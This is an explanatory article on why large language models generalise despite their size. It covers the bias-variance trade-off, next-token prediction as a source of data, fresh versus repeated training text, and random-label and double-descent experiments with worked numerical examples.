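# Why Large Language Models Mostly Avoid Overfitting: Next-Word Prediction, Corpus Size and Model Size

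## Overfitting and why large language models seem to defy it

A statistical or machine-learning model overfits when it learns accidents of its training data along with, or instead of, patterns that hold in new data. It then does very well on the training examples and worse on everything else. By the usual account, the risk grows with the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of parameters, sometimes hundreds of billions. Yet larger models generally predict unfamiliar text better than smaller ones, and researchers disagree about why.

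### Twelve points and a thousand rows

The simplest case of overfitting is drawing a curve through points. A polynomial is a sum of powers of x, each multiplied by a coefficient, and its degree is the highest power in the sum. A straight line (degree 1) can pass through any two points, a parabola (degree 2) through any three, and a polynomial of degree 11 through any twelve, provided no two share the same x. The curve will pass through every point even if half of each point's height is measurement error.

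Duersch and Catanach (2021), in *Parsimonious Inference*, fitted polynomials of degree 20 to only 12 points. Such a polynomial has 21 coefficients, and 12 points determine only 12 of them, which leaves 9 free. Suppose the points are at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, and one of these polynomials passes through all of them. Adding one millionth of the product (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 12) gives a second curve. The product is zero at all 12 points, so both curves fit the data perfectly and there is no basis in the data for choosing between them. Their predictions differ by 0.03 at x = 6.5, halfway along, and by 479 at x = 13, one step beyond the data.

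A common remedy is to hold out a point, track how well the curve predicts it during training, and stop when the prediction is best. Duersch and Catanach did this with each of the 12 points in turn and averaged the resulting curves. They then tried an idealised version with 1,000 extra points from the true process, used only to decide when to stop. The curves still had spurious bends that closely followed the original 12 points. These bends were avoidable, since their own method, which weighs a curve's complexity against its fit, found a much simpler curve from the same points and the same high powers of x. They argue that part of the problem is that ordinary training may never try the simple curves.

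The same counting applies to a more ordinary problem, in which a neural network with a million weights (the usual word for a network's parameters) learns to predict one outcome from a table of 1,000 hospital patients with 50 columns of measurements. The network has 1,000 weights for every patient. Duersch and Catanach point out that with n observations and a larger number k of parameters, there are always at least k − n directions in which the parameters can change slightly without changing the fit. That gives at least 9 directions for the polynomial and 999,000 for the network.

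Suppose, in the worst case, that the outcomes are coin flips, unrelated to the measurements. A large enough network can still reproduce all 1,000 of them, but it will be right only about half the time on the next 1,000 patients. According to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that typical networks, trained in the usual way, easily memorise a random dataset as large as the real one they were designed for.

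### Measuring the damage

A perfect score on the training data therefore proves little, so practitioners hold some data back from training. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that a system trained on all the data could memorise the data points, with no guarantee that it works on new ones.

Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. The training loss is the average error on the training data, and the held-out loss is the average error on data kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the held-out loss minus the training loss. In the coin-flip table, if loss is the share of wrong answers, the training loss is 0 and the held-out loss is about 0.5, so the gap is also about 0.5.

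In a weak sense, overfitting is a widening gap between training loss and held-out loss, and it need not do any harm. If training loss falls from 3.0 to 2.0 while held-out loss falls from 3.1 to 2.5, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5, but the model has still improved. In the strong sense, held-out loss itself rises as training goes on or as the model gets bigger. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, uses the word literally to mean a very close fit to noisy data, and argues that such a fit does not inevitably lead to poor predictions.

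The textbook explanation of why bigger models should do worse is the trade-off between bias and variance. Imagine collecting 12 fresh points many times over and fitting a new curve each time. Bias is the distance between the average of those curves and the truth. Variance is how widely the curves scatter around their own average. When error is squared distance, the two add up neatly:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

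A straight line fitted to data barely changes from one sample to the next, but it misses any curve in the true relationship, so it has low variance and high bias. An unconstrained polynomial of degree 20 can follow such curves, but the fit changes greatly between samples. As the model grows, held-out error should therefore follow a U shape, falling while bias shrinks and rising once the growth in variance outweighs the drop in bias, with the best model somewhere in the middle.

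Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks "trade-off" is the wrong word for the relationship between bias and variance. On three problems, he compared a polynomial of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with coefficients penalised more heavily at higher powers. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as both others at every size of training set. It can have low bias and low variance together because it bends only when fitting the data requires it. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that the number of parameters alone cannot predict overfitting. Much depends on which of the many possible curves the training procedure tends to produce.

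### How text becomes training data

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word, using a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The training task is next-token prediction. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the data.

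The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Loss, −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The cat | sat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
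| The cat sat | on | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The cat sat on | the | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The cat sat on the | mat | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The losses add up to 9.72 nats, the unit that comes from using the natural logarithm, and the average over the five predictions is 1.94. A model would have the same average loss if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time. If it were guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its average loss would be 10.8.

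The same sentence can show how overfitting raises the loss on other text. Suppose a model trains on it a thousand times, until it gives "mat" a probability of 0.99 and the loss on that word falls to 0.01. In some other text, the cat sat on the floor. If training has lowered the probability of "floor" from 0.1 to 0.0001, the loss on that word has risen from 2.3 to 9.2.

A six-word sentence gives five training examples, and a corpus of 300 billion tokens gives roughly 300 billion, compared with 1,000 from the table of patients. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Tokens per parameter is the number of training tokens, repeats included, divided by the number of weights. Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind model that set the standard for dividing computing power between model size and data, used 20. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026)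 compiles the figures for 257 models whose developers publish the number of training tokens and weights. Among dense models, which use all their weights on every token, the median is 1,040 tokens per parameter for models with 1 to 10 billion weights and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

The word "over-parametrised" causes confusion because it has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, a model is over-parametrised when it has enough parameters to fit its training set exactly, including the noise. Theorists call this exact fit interpolation. *Fit without fear* (2021) describes this setting as one where families of different predictors fit the data exactly, as the polynomials of degree 20 did. In the loose sense, the word means only that a model has very many parameters, or more parameters than training examples.

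A model with many parameters may still be able to represent only simple functions. A formula that adds up a million weights and multiplies x by the total has a million parameters but can only produce a straight line through the origin. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) therefore warns that comparing the number of parameters with the number of data points does not settle whether a model is over-parametrised. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that deep networks in general can fit the training set perfectly for most tasks. Wilson, however, notes that large language models are in many cases not over-parametrised.

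### The case of GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 made the puzzle clear. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of the same design, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The smallest had 2,400 training tokens per parameter, and the largest, GPT-3 itself, had 1.7. By the textbook trade-off, the largest models should have been the most likely to overfit.

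The training was not strictly single-pass either. The largest source, a filtered web crawl of 410 billion tokens, supplied 60% of the training mix, but the run covered less than half of the crawl. It went through Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens 3.4 times. Brown and colleagues deliberately accepted "a small amount of overfitting" in return for higher-quality training text.

The researchers found very little overfitting. They tracked the loss on held-out text from the same mix of sources as the training set, after removing passages that duplicated training text, since copies would have made the held-out loss look better than it was. The gap between training and held-out loss grew only minimally with model size and training time, and they attributed most of the gap to a difference in difficulty between the two sets of text. Because these losses are averages over a great many tokens, they rule out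 widespread overfitting but are much weaker evidence about any particular passage.

Language models can still overfit, though. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting in models trained on their full corpus of about 22 billion tokens, except possibly in the largest, which had around 1.5 billion parameters. When they cut the corpus by a factor of 1,024, to about 20 million tokens, models began to overfit very early in training. The amount of text clearly affects whether a model overfits, but it may not be the whole explanation.

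### Three views and four questions

According to the data view, fresh text prevents overfitting. Next-token prediction turns a corpus into billions or trillions of examples, and the model sees most of them only once, so it has little chance to learn the quirks of any single passage. Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 did not overfit significantly "precisely due to the large amount of data".

The learner view is that very large networks generalise by their nature, because training tends to find simple solutions among the many that would fit the data. The evidence includes networks that predict new data well after fitting noisy training data exactly, and double descent, in which error on held-out data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows.

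According to the hidden-overfitting view, language models do overfit, but a good average loss hides it. A model might memorize some passages word for word, or do better on test questions it has seen in training than on new ones, while its average loss over billions of tokens barely changes.

These views can be partly true together, and four questions help distinguish them. One is how many independent examples a corpus really holds. The five predictions in the cat sentence are less independent than five patients would be, because they all come from one short text by one writer. Web pages also repeat text from one another. The effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the dependent ones in the corpus. If it is far below the token count, the data view is weaker.

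Whether a model has more parameters than its data can determine depends on how we count the data. GPT-3 had more training tokens than weights, so the k − n rule doesn't guarantee it any free directions. If we count only independent examples, the rule might guarantee some.

If large language models avoid overfitting because they train on fresh text, repeating old text should eventually cause it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that with more epochs, training loss kept falling but held-out loss at some point began to rise. It is less clear how many times a model can repeat its data before this happens, and what determines that number.

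The last question is whether this carries over to small datasets. Changing the training task can't turn a table of 1,000 patients into 300 billion examples. If language models avoid overfitting only because they have abundant data, a network with a million weights should still do badly on that table unless something restrains it. It might do well if large networks generalise by their nature.

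## The first view: enough fresh text prevents overfitting

The data view claims that text provides too many examples for even a very large model to fit their accidental patterns, and that training on an example for the first time improves, on average, the model's predictions for new text, whatever the model's size. Either claim could hold without the other. Training a hundred times on the same trillion tokens provides many examples, but they are fresh only on the first pass, while every example is fresh in a single pass through one novel, but there are few of them.

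### Labels for free

Somebody has to record the outcome for every patient in the table, whereas text supplies its own answers. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write the training loss for documents of n tokens as an average over n prediction problems, one for each token:

L(q) = −E[ (1/n) Σᵢ ln q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here q is the language model, xᵢ is the i-th token of a document, and E is the average over documents from the source of the training text. A thousand news articles of 1,000 tokens each provide a thousand examples for learning to sort articles by topic and about a million for learning to predict the next token, although neighbouring predictions are far from independent.

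Each answer can also carry more information than a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery, which carries at most one bit. The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) gives the maximum for next-token prediction as the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 15.6 bits for 50,257 tokens. Real text carries much less than that because most tokens are fairly predictable.

In August 2025 a commenter called highfrequency made this argument on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in a thread about an article called *The lottery ticket hypothesis*. Playing devil's advocate against the article's explanation of why huge models work, the commenter argued that the main insight was to frame the problem as next-word prediction, which "immediately creates an internet-scale dataset with trillions of labeled examples". On this view, the trade-off between bias and variance still holds for large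 language models, and people simply found far more data and the hardware to learn from it. The commenter said earlier attempts at bigger models showed little improvement because the data was too small or its structure too simple.

Least-squares fitting shows how the trade-off can still hold. When a fit with k parameters uses n independent examples, the variance of its fitted values averages σ²k/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. That average is a tenth of the noise variance with 100 parameters and 1,000 examples, and also with 100,000 parameters and a million examples. Held-out error still follows a U-shaped curve, but its lowest point moves towards larger models as the data grows. This is only an analogy, because a language model is not a least-squares fit, but the commenter's argument depends on it.

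### Text varied enough to reward size

Many examples are not enough to make a large model useful. If the data were points scattered around a straight line, a trillion of them would determine the line very precisely, and a polynomial of degree 20 would have nothing more to find. The data view also depends on text containing patterns that small models miss and larger ones can learn.

Jason Wei of OpenAI described next-word prediction as "massively multi-task learning" in his slides (Wei, in *Intuitions on language models*). Predicting the last word of "The capital of Azerbaijan is Baku" takes geography. Predicting the end of an arithmetic answer key takes addition, and predicting whether a film review ends in "good" or "bad" takes an understanding of its tone. Other tasks are less clear-cut, as in a biography that says Joe Biden married Neilia Hunter, a student. Predicting the name takes world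 knowledge and predicting the comma takes knowledge of punctuation, but Wei suggests that "student" may be impossible to predict.

Wei also guesses at why larger models do better. A small model has few parameters, so it stores only the most useful facts and relies on simple correlations. A large model can also store rare facts and learn more complicated rules. Part of that gain would be memorisation, which supporters of the hidden-overfitting view consider a problem.

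*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes two ways that data can make a larger model no better. The data can be so simple that a model learns all of it and stops improving, or so noisy that there is nothing further to learn. Large collections of ordinary text seem to avoid both problems. The author also suggests that because people write about the same concept hundreds of times in slightly different words, learning the concept probably takes fewer parameters than storing every version. The author calls this idea speculative and admits that much of the post is "vibes".

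Cao and Vempala prove a firmer result about tests that look at a passage and the k tokens after it and output 0 or 1, for example 1 if a calculation contains a mistake. If a test outputs 1 more often on the model's continuations than on real ones, by a margin ε, then reweighting the model's probabilities with that test can lower the loss by at least ε²/4k per token. With a margin of 0.1 and a window of 10 tokens, the reduction is at least 0.00025 nats per token.

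The reweighted model is only slightly larger than the current one. So if the best model of a slightly larger size does not lower the loss by that much, the current model must already pass every such test up to a given complexity.

The theorem covers recurrent networks, which read text with a fixed-size working memory, whereas most current language models are transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at each size, and its bound on running time grows exponentially with k. Most importantly for overfitting, the loss in the formula is an average over the source itself, not over a finite sample from it. The theorem therefore helps explain why larger models do better when data is unlimited, but it assumes that overfitting is absent.

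### Why fresh text gives unbiased gradients

The claim about freshness has a short mathematical argument behind it, which Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, sets out for training that uses each example once. Let w stand for the model's weights, x for the text so far and y for the next token, and let Q_w(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to y. The quantity that training ought to reduce is the held-out loss:

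L(w) = −E[ ln Q_w(y | x) ]

The average runs over all pairs (x, y) that the source of the text could produce. Nobody can compute it, because we have only N stored examples from that source. The average loss over those examples has a similar form but a different minimum. If no x occurs twice, a flexible enough model can bring the loss on the examples to zero by giving probability 1 to whichever token followed each x. The model is then completely certain at every training point, even where the real continuation was uncertain, and Aitchison equates this false certainty with overfitting.

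Training does not minimise the average in one go, however. At step t it takes a batch of B examples, computes the batch loss

L̃(w_t) = −(1/B) Σᵢ ln Q_{w_t}(yᵢ | xᵢ)

and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. That direction comes from the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Now suppose that the batch is fresh. Its examples come from the same source as held-out text. The current weights depend only on earlier batches, so they are independent of the new examples. Each term in the sum therefore has the expected value L(w_t), and so does the average of the terms:

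E[ L̃(w_t) | w_t ] = L(w_t)

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The batch gradient is also unbiased, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. So, on average, each step goes downhill on the held-out loss. This argument does not depend on the number of weights.

On a second pass, the weights already depend on the example, so the argument breaks down. To see how, go back to the cat. Suppose that across all text "The cat sat on the" continues with "mat" half the time and with "floor" the other half, and that a tiny model gives "mat" a probability p and "floor" the rest. The held-out loss is lowest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5. Suppose the model starts there and one training example with "mat" pushes p up to 0.9. The possible next steps are:

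| Next training example | Loss on it | Slope of the loss in p | Effect on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, ending in "mat" | 0.11 | −1.1 | rises |
| Fresh, ending in "floor" | 2.30 | +10 | falls |
| Average of the two fresh cases | 1.20 | +4.4 | falls |
| The old "mat" example again | 0.11 | −1.1 | rises |

At p = 0.9, the held-out loss is 1.20. This is also the average loss on a fresh example, and training on fresh examples brings p back down on average. Training on the old example again gives a loss of 0.11 and pushes p further up. With enough repeats, p approaches 1, the training loss goes to zero, and the held-out loss grows without limit. In a real model, billions of weights serve a vast number of contexts at once, so a single repeat increases the held-out loss far less.

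The example also shows a weakness in the argument for fresh data. The step from 0.5 to 0.9 came from a fresh example, yet it raised the held-out loss from 0.69 to 1.20. Unbiased steps go in the right direction only on average, so one large step can make the held-out loss worse. Aitchison therefore assumes a small learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step), and even then promises only a local optimum. He also notes that a model that starts out overfitted and trains only briefly may still be overfitted at the end. A new web page that copies one already used in training does not count as fresh, because the weights already depend on its contents.

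As evidence that the argument fits practice, Aitchison cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training. The model's probabilities matched how often it was right, whereas overfitted networks tend to be overconfident.

### An early experiment with single-pass training

In 2019, language models were normally trained on the same data many times. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists 100 epochs, or passes through the data, for OpenAI's first GPT model and 40 for BERT, a Google model that learns to fill in missing words. Training for ten epochs is roughly the same as training once on a shuffled corpus that contains ten copies of everything. Sampling from the real source would almost never produce the same example repeatedly, and Komatsuzaki thought this mismatch was a primary cause of overfitting.

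To test the idea, he trained a transformer with 45 million parameters twice, for 65,000 steps each time. One run used 450 million tokens once and the other used 45 million tokens ten times, so both took the same amount of computing. The run on repeated text needed all 65,000 steps to reach its best loss. The run on fresh text reached the same loss after about 20,000 steps, 3.3 times as fast. The speed-up was also 3.3 for a model with 128 million parameters, but only 1.9 for one with 18 million. This fits the data view, in which repetition does less harm to a model that is small relative to its data.

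Repeating the text still helped substantially. Twenty thousand steps used about 138 million fresh tokens, so ten passes over the small corpus of 45 million tokens were worth roughly three times its size in fresh tokens.

Komatsuzaki also tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off a random share of a network's internal features at each training step. On fresh text it only slowed training, and higher rates slowed it more. With dropout on, the model trained at about the same speed on fresh and repeated text, which he took as a sign that dropout keeps a model from memorising individual examples. Much of the advantage of fresh text in his experiment therefore came from not needing dropout.

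Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the dropout test on larger models. They trained BERT-style models on 10 billion tokens of web text, and next-token models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a large deduplicated corpus. They compared no dropout with rates of 10% and 30%, and tried dropout for only the first 35% of training. The models without dropout had the lowest held-out loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. They were marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

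If these models had been overfitting badly, a remedy for overfitting should have helped in at least some cases. But the evidence only covers models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, 1/125 the size of GPT-3, and Liu and colleagues note that overfitting tends to grow with the number of parameters.

### What GPT-3 trained on

Brown and colleagues could have trained GPT-3 without using any sequence twice, since the web crawl they started from held nearly a trillion words. They found that lightly filtered crawl text was of lower quality than curated collections, so they filtered it heavily and drew more often on the sources they rated higher:

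| Source | Tokens available (billions) | Share of training mix | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages found through links) | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

By these figures, about a fifth of the 300 billion training tokens were repeats.

Brown and colleagues published their training curves in a discussion of contamination, the leakage of test questions into training data. They expected leaks to be common in web text, but argued that the effects might be small because even the largest model did not overfit much.

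Aitchison's argument supports their view that the small gap between training and held-out loss arose mostly because the two sets of text differed in difficulty. A training curve normally records the loss on each batch before the model trains on that batch, so for the four-fifths of GPT-3's tokens that were new, the training loss was already a kind of held-out loss. Komatsuzaki made the same point in 2019, writing that in single-pass training the average loss over recent batches approximately equals the test loss, so a separate validation set is not crucial. Any gap due to repetition had to come from the remaining fifth and would probably have widened as the models grew, whereas a gap due to difficulty could stay much the same at every size.

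The same reasoning makes the small gap weaker evidence than the fact that held-out loss kept falling as the models grew, since single-pass training produces a small gap almost automatically. Brown and colleagues also considered whether the loss was falling because the models were learning spurious details of their corpus. One check used the Penn Treebank, a text collection that predates the modern internet and so is unlikely to have leaked into the training data. GPT-3's perplexity on it (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 20.5, and the previous best for a model without training on that task was 35.8.

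### How many passes recent models make

For a few years, the largest models seldom trained on much repeated text. *No Train No Gain* (2023) reports that even the most expensive models typically trained within one epoch, or one pass through the data, because the computing budget ran out before they had used all the text. Many developers still publish only a total token count, but some of the more open ones give enough detail to work out the number of passes.

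*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes main training runs of at most one pass over the corpus. The developers extended the training schedule of the model with 7 billion parameters to reach exactly one epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens, and they stopped the model with 32 billion parameters at 5.5 trillion. A short later stage reused some of the best text from the main corpus. Among the institute's previous models, the larger ones made more passes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) gives a corpus of 3.9 trillion tokens and main runs of 3.9, 5 and 6.06 trillion for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, so the largest averaged about 1.6 passes.

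Other developers repeat selectively. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that the Chinese model's developers sorted web pages into buckets by quality and trained on the best bucket for more than 3.2 passes. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the model's Swiss developers used some datasets in more than one stage of training and changed the random seed at each stage so that documents would not repeat in the same order. On a much smaller scale, *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model that trained for about 42 billion tokens on a corpus of 20.1 billion, or roughly two passes.

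*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest accounting, listing the number of passes for every source used to train Soofi S, a German and English model with about 32 billion parameters. In the first and longest phase, repetition expanded 16.35 trillion raw tokens into a pool of 23.05 trillion, of which the run used about 20 trillion. The planned number of passes was 2 to 6 for high-quality and synthetic web text, 3 for curated code, 4 for mathematical web pages and 0 for medium-quality web text. Good German web text was scarce, so its main source got 8.4. In the second phase, Droste and colleagues typically cut repeated sources back to one pass or replaced them with fresher versions, to add new signal instead of repeating "saturated data".

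The developers of Soofi S used their good text a second time before using the medium-quality text once, although a strict reading of the claim about freshness would suggest the reverse. Aitchison's argument does not show that they were wrong, because a fresh batch gives an unbiased estimate only of the loss on text from its own source. Repeating high-quality text biases the estimate, but developers care more about lowering the loss on that text than on text of poor quality. Experiments with repeated data can measure how large the bias becomes after two, four or eight passes.

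### A small gap can come with a high loss

A model can have a generalisation gap of zero and still be useless. For example, a model that guesses uniformly over the vocabulary has a loss of 10.8 on both training and held-out text.

Training on fresh text does not always fix this. Imagine a model that is an enormous lookup table, with a separate row of probabilities for every possible stretch of preceding text. Each row starts out uniform, and training on an example changes only the row for that exact stretch. Long stretches of text almost never recur, so nearly every new example falls on a row that training has never changed. The loss on each fresh batch and the held-out loss both stay near 10.8 for trillions of tokens. All of Aitchison's conditions hold and every gradient is unbiased. Yet if the steps are large enough, the table memorises its entire training corpus, and this is not visible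 in the training curve.

Real networks avoid this because they use the same weights for every passage, so a training step on one passage also changes the predictions for many others, mostly for the better. The reason these changes help lies in the network's design and how training adjusts its weights, not in the number or freshness of the examples.

Unbiased gradients don't determine how fast the held-out loss falls, or whether it falls at all, as the lookup table shows. In Komatsuzaki's single-pass runs, the held-out loss fell in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power −0.067, over the range where this pattern held. At that rate, ten times as many steps lower the loss by about 14%, and halving it would take about 31,000 times as many. Larger models followed the pattern for longer before levelling off.

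The difference between direction and speed also weakens one of Aitchison's conclusions. Bayesian methods average the predictions of many plausible settings of the weights, and researchers developed them for neural networks partly to curb overfitting. Aitchison shows that the ideal Bayesian average minimises the expected held-out loss given the data so far. Ordinary single-pass training has the same objective, so he sees no good reason to expect Bayesian methods to do better on overfitting or calibration. But two methods with the same objective can make different amounts of progress towards it from the same text. The exact Bayesian average makes the best possible use of every example if its assumptions are right, while ordinary training uses each example for one small adjustment. Aitchison himself expects faster training algorithms to become more valuable when a model sees each example only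 once.

Model size raises a similar difficulty. Aitchison's argument applies about equally well to the smallest and largest of Brown and colleagues' eight models, so it gives no reason to expect the largest to have the lower held-out loss. Noisy steps could in principle have scattered its 175 billion weights so badly that it had the highest held-out loss of the eight, with hardly any gap between its training and held-out losses. A supporter of the data view can reply that text has enough structure for larger models to learn more from it, and that 300 billion tokens were enough to keep the variance down. But at 1.7 tokens per parameter, the least-squares formula would put the variance at more than half the noise, so a supporter would still have to explain why such a large network learned so well from so little text per weight.

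## The second view: very large networks generalise even when they fit the data exactly

Supporters of the learner view look for the reason large networks generalise in the networks themselves. Most of their evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers often train a network on the same pictures many times, until it labels every one correctly. Fresh training data cannot explain why such a network also does well on pictures it has not seen.

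### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran the best-known of these experiments. They used CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. First they trained several standard networks on the real labels. Then they gave every photograph a random label and trained the same networks again. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the usual remedies for overfitting switched off:

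| Network | Weights | Real labels: training photos | Real labels: new photos | Random labels: training photos | Random labels: new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

The Inception network had about 30 weights per training photograph. It could memorise 50,000 random labels, yet when trained on the real labels it classified 86% of new photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Its size was the same both times, so size cannot explain the difference. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

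The networks fitted the random labels, so training can reach more than simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses this result to answer a possible defence of the textbook account, that training only ever reaches a small, simple subset of the functions a network can represent. The usual remedies for overfitting also explain little of the networks' accuracy on new data. Random cropping of the photographs and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, together raised Inception's accuracy on new photographs from 86% to 89%.

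In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels. They had memorised the wrong labels but still learned from the right ones. Researchers call a perfect fit to noisy data "benign overfitting" when it does little or no harm to predictions.

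Benign overfitting still leaves a wide generalisation gap between training and held-out error. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, if noise makes even the best possible rule wrong 10% of the time, a model with no training errors has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however much data it has. The model overfits in the weak sense, but its held-out error may be close to the best possible.

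### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) combined the textbook curve and the new results into a single curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. As a model grows, its held-out error first follows the usual U shape, peaks near the interpolation threshold (the size at which the model can just fit the training data exactly), and then falls again. They found this double descent in several kinds of model, including neural networks and decision trees. The second descent can end below the lowest point of the first, although *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

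*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran and colleagues, 2019) extended the finding to modern image networks. The peak appeared as networks grew wider, as training went on longer and as the dataset changed in size. According to *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026), Nakkiran and colleagues linked these cases through "effective model complexity", roughly the number of examples that a training procedure can fit. The peak comes where this number is about equal to the number of training examples. More data can therefore make a model worse by moving it closer to its peak.

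Wrong labels make the peak much clearer. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) describes an experiment with small networks and 4,000 images of handwritten digits. When the labels were correct, the error on new digits fell steadily as the networks grew wider, but when 10% or 20% of the labels were randomised, it peaked around the interpolation threshold. Convolutional networks, a design suited to images, showed a peak on CIFAR-10 even when no labels were randomised.

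Cheng and Spiegel tested where the peak comes from by training convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. The best possible prediction is then to give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. Near the threshold, the networks had an average loss of 8.66 because they were confident and usually wrong. Cheng and Spiegel then averaged the predictions of many networks from eight runs of a different training method, which adds random noise to each step and favours small weights. The averaged prediction had a loss of 2.30, almost exactly the best possible. They take the difference as a sign that much of the peak comes from relying on one closely fitted network instead of averaging over many plausible ones. But averaging alone did not remove the peak, since the loss of 16 ordinarily trained networks averaged together still rose between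 two widths near the threshold.

### How a perfect fit can be harmless

Linear regression shows why the error can fall again. The equation w₁ + w₂ = 10 has infinitely many solutions, including (10, 0), (20, −10) and (5, 5). The sums of their squares are 100, 500 and 50. No solution has a smaller sum than (5, 5), so it is called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) reaches it because each step changes both weights by the same amount. Gradient descent from zero also finds the minimum-norm solution in larger linear models, because each step moves the weights only in directions that the training examples determine and leaves them at zero in all other directions.

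Now suppose that there are n = 100 observations of pure noise with variance σ², and a model that tries to predict them from p unrelated features, all independent and normally distributed. Any pattern it finds is spurious. On new data, the average squared error that the fit adds is

σ² p / (n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1

σ² n / (p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1

where the second line assumes the minimum-norm solution. This gives:

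| Number of features p | Added error (multiples of σ²) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With 100 features, exactly one solution fits all 100 observations. Some combinations of features barely vary in the data, so the model needs huge weights on them to reproduce the noise, and those weights cause large errors on new data. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, trace the peak to such poorly sampled directions. With 10,000 features, the minimum-norm solution spreads the noise over all of them, so each weight is tiny and the 10,000 contributions mostly cancel on a new observation.

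A useful model also has to keep the real pattern. For example, a model might have one feature with variance 1 that truly predicts the outcome and 10,000 junk features with variance 0.0001 each. In the minimum-norm fit, the junk acts like a penalty on the real feature's weight, with a strength equal to the total junk variance, which is 1. With 100 observations, the fit recovers about 100/(100 + 1), or 99%, of the true weight. The model fits all 100 noisy observations exactly, yet the noise adds only about 2% of its own variance to the error on new data. Half of that comes through the junk features and half through the small error in the real feature's weight.

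This result depends on the variance and number of the junk features. If they also have variance 1, the penalty is 10,000, the fit recovers only 1% of the true weight, and the model predicts almost nothing. If there are only 200 junk features, the noise adds about its full variance to the error. Overfitting is benign when the real pattern lies in a few strong directions and the noise is spread over far more weak directions than there are examples. Rocks and Mehta add that a model can overfit even without noise, because any part of the pattern it cannot represent acts like noise.

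These conditions often fail. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes data with many more dimensions than examples. The degree-20 polynomial had one input and 12 points, and its exact fits were harmful. Tempered overfitting falls between benign and harmful, with extra error that neither vanishes nor grows without limit as the data grows. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) places many practical cases in this middle range, though much closer to benign.

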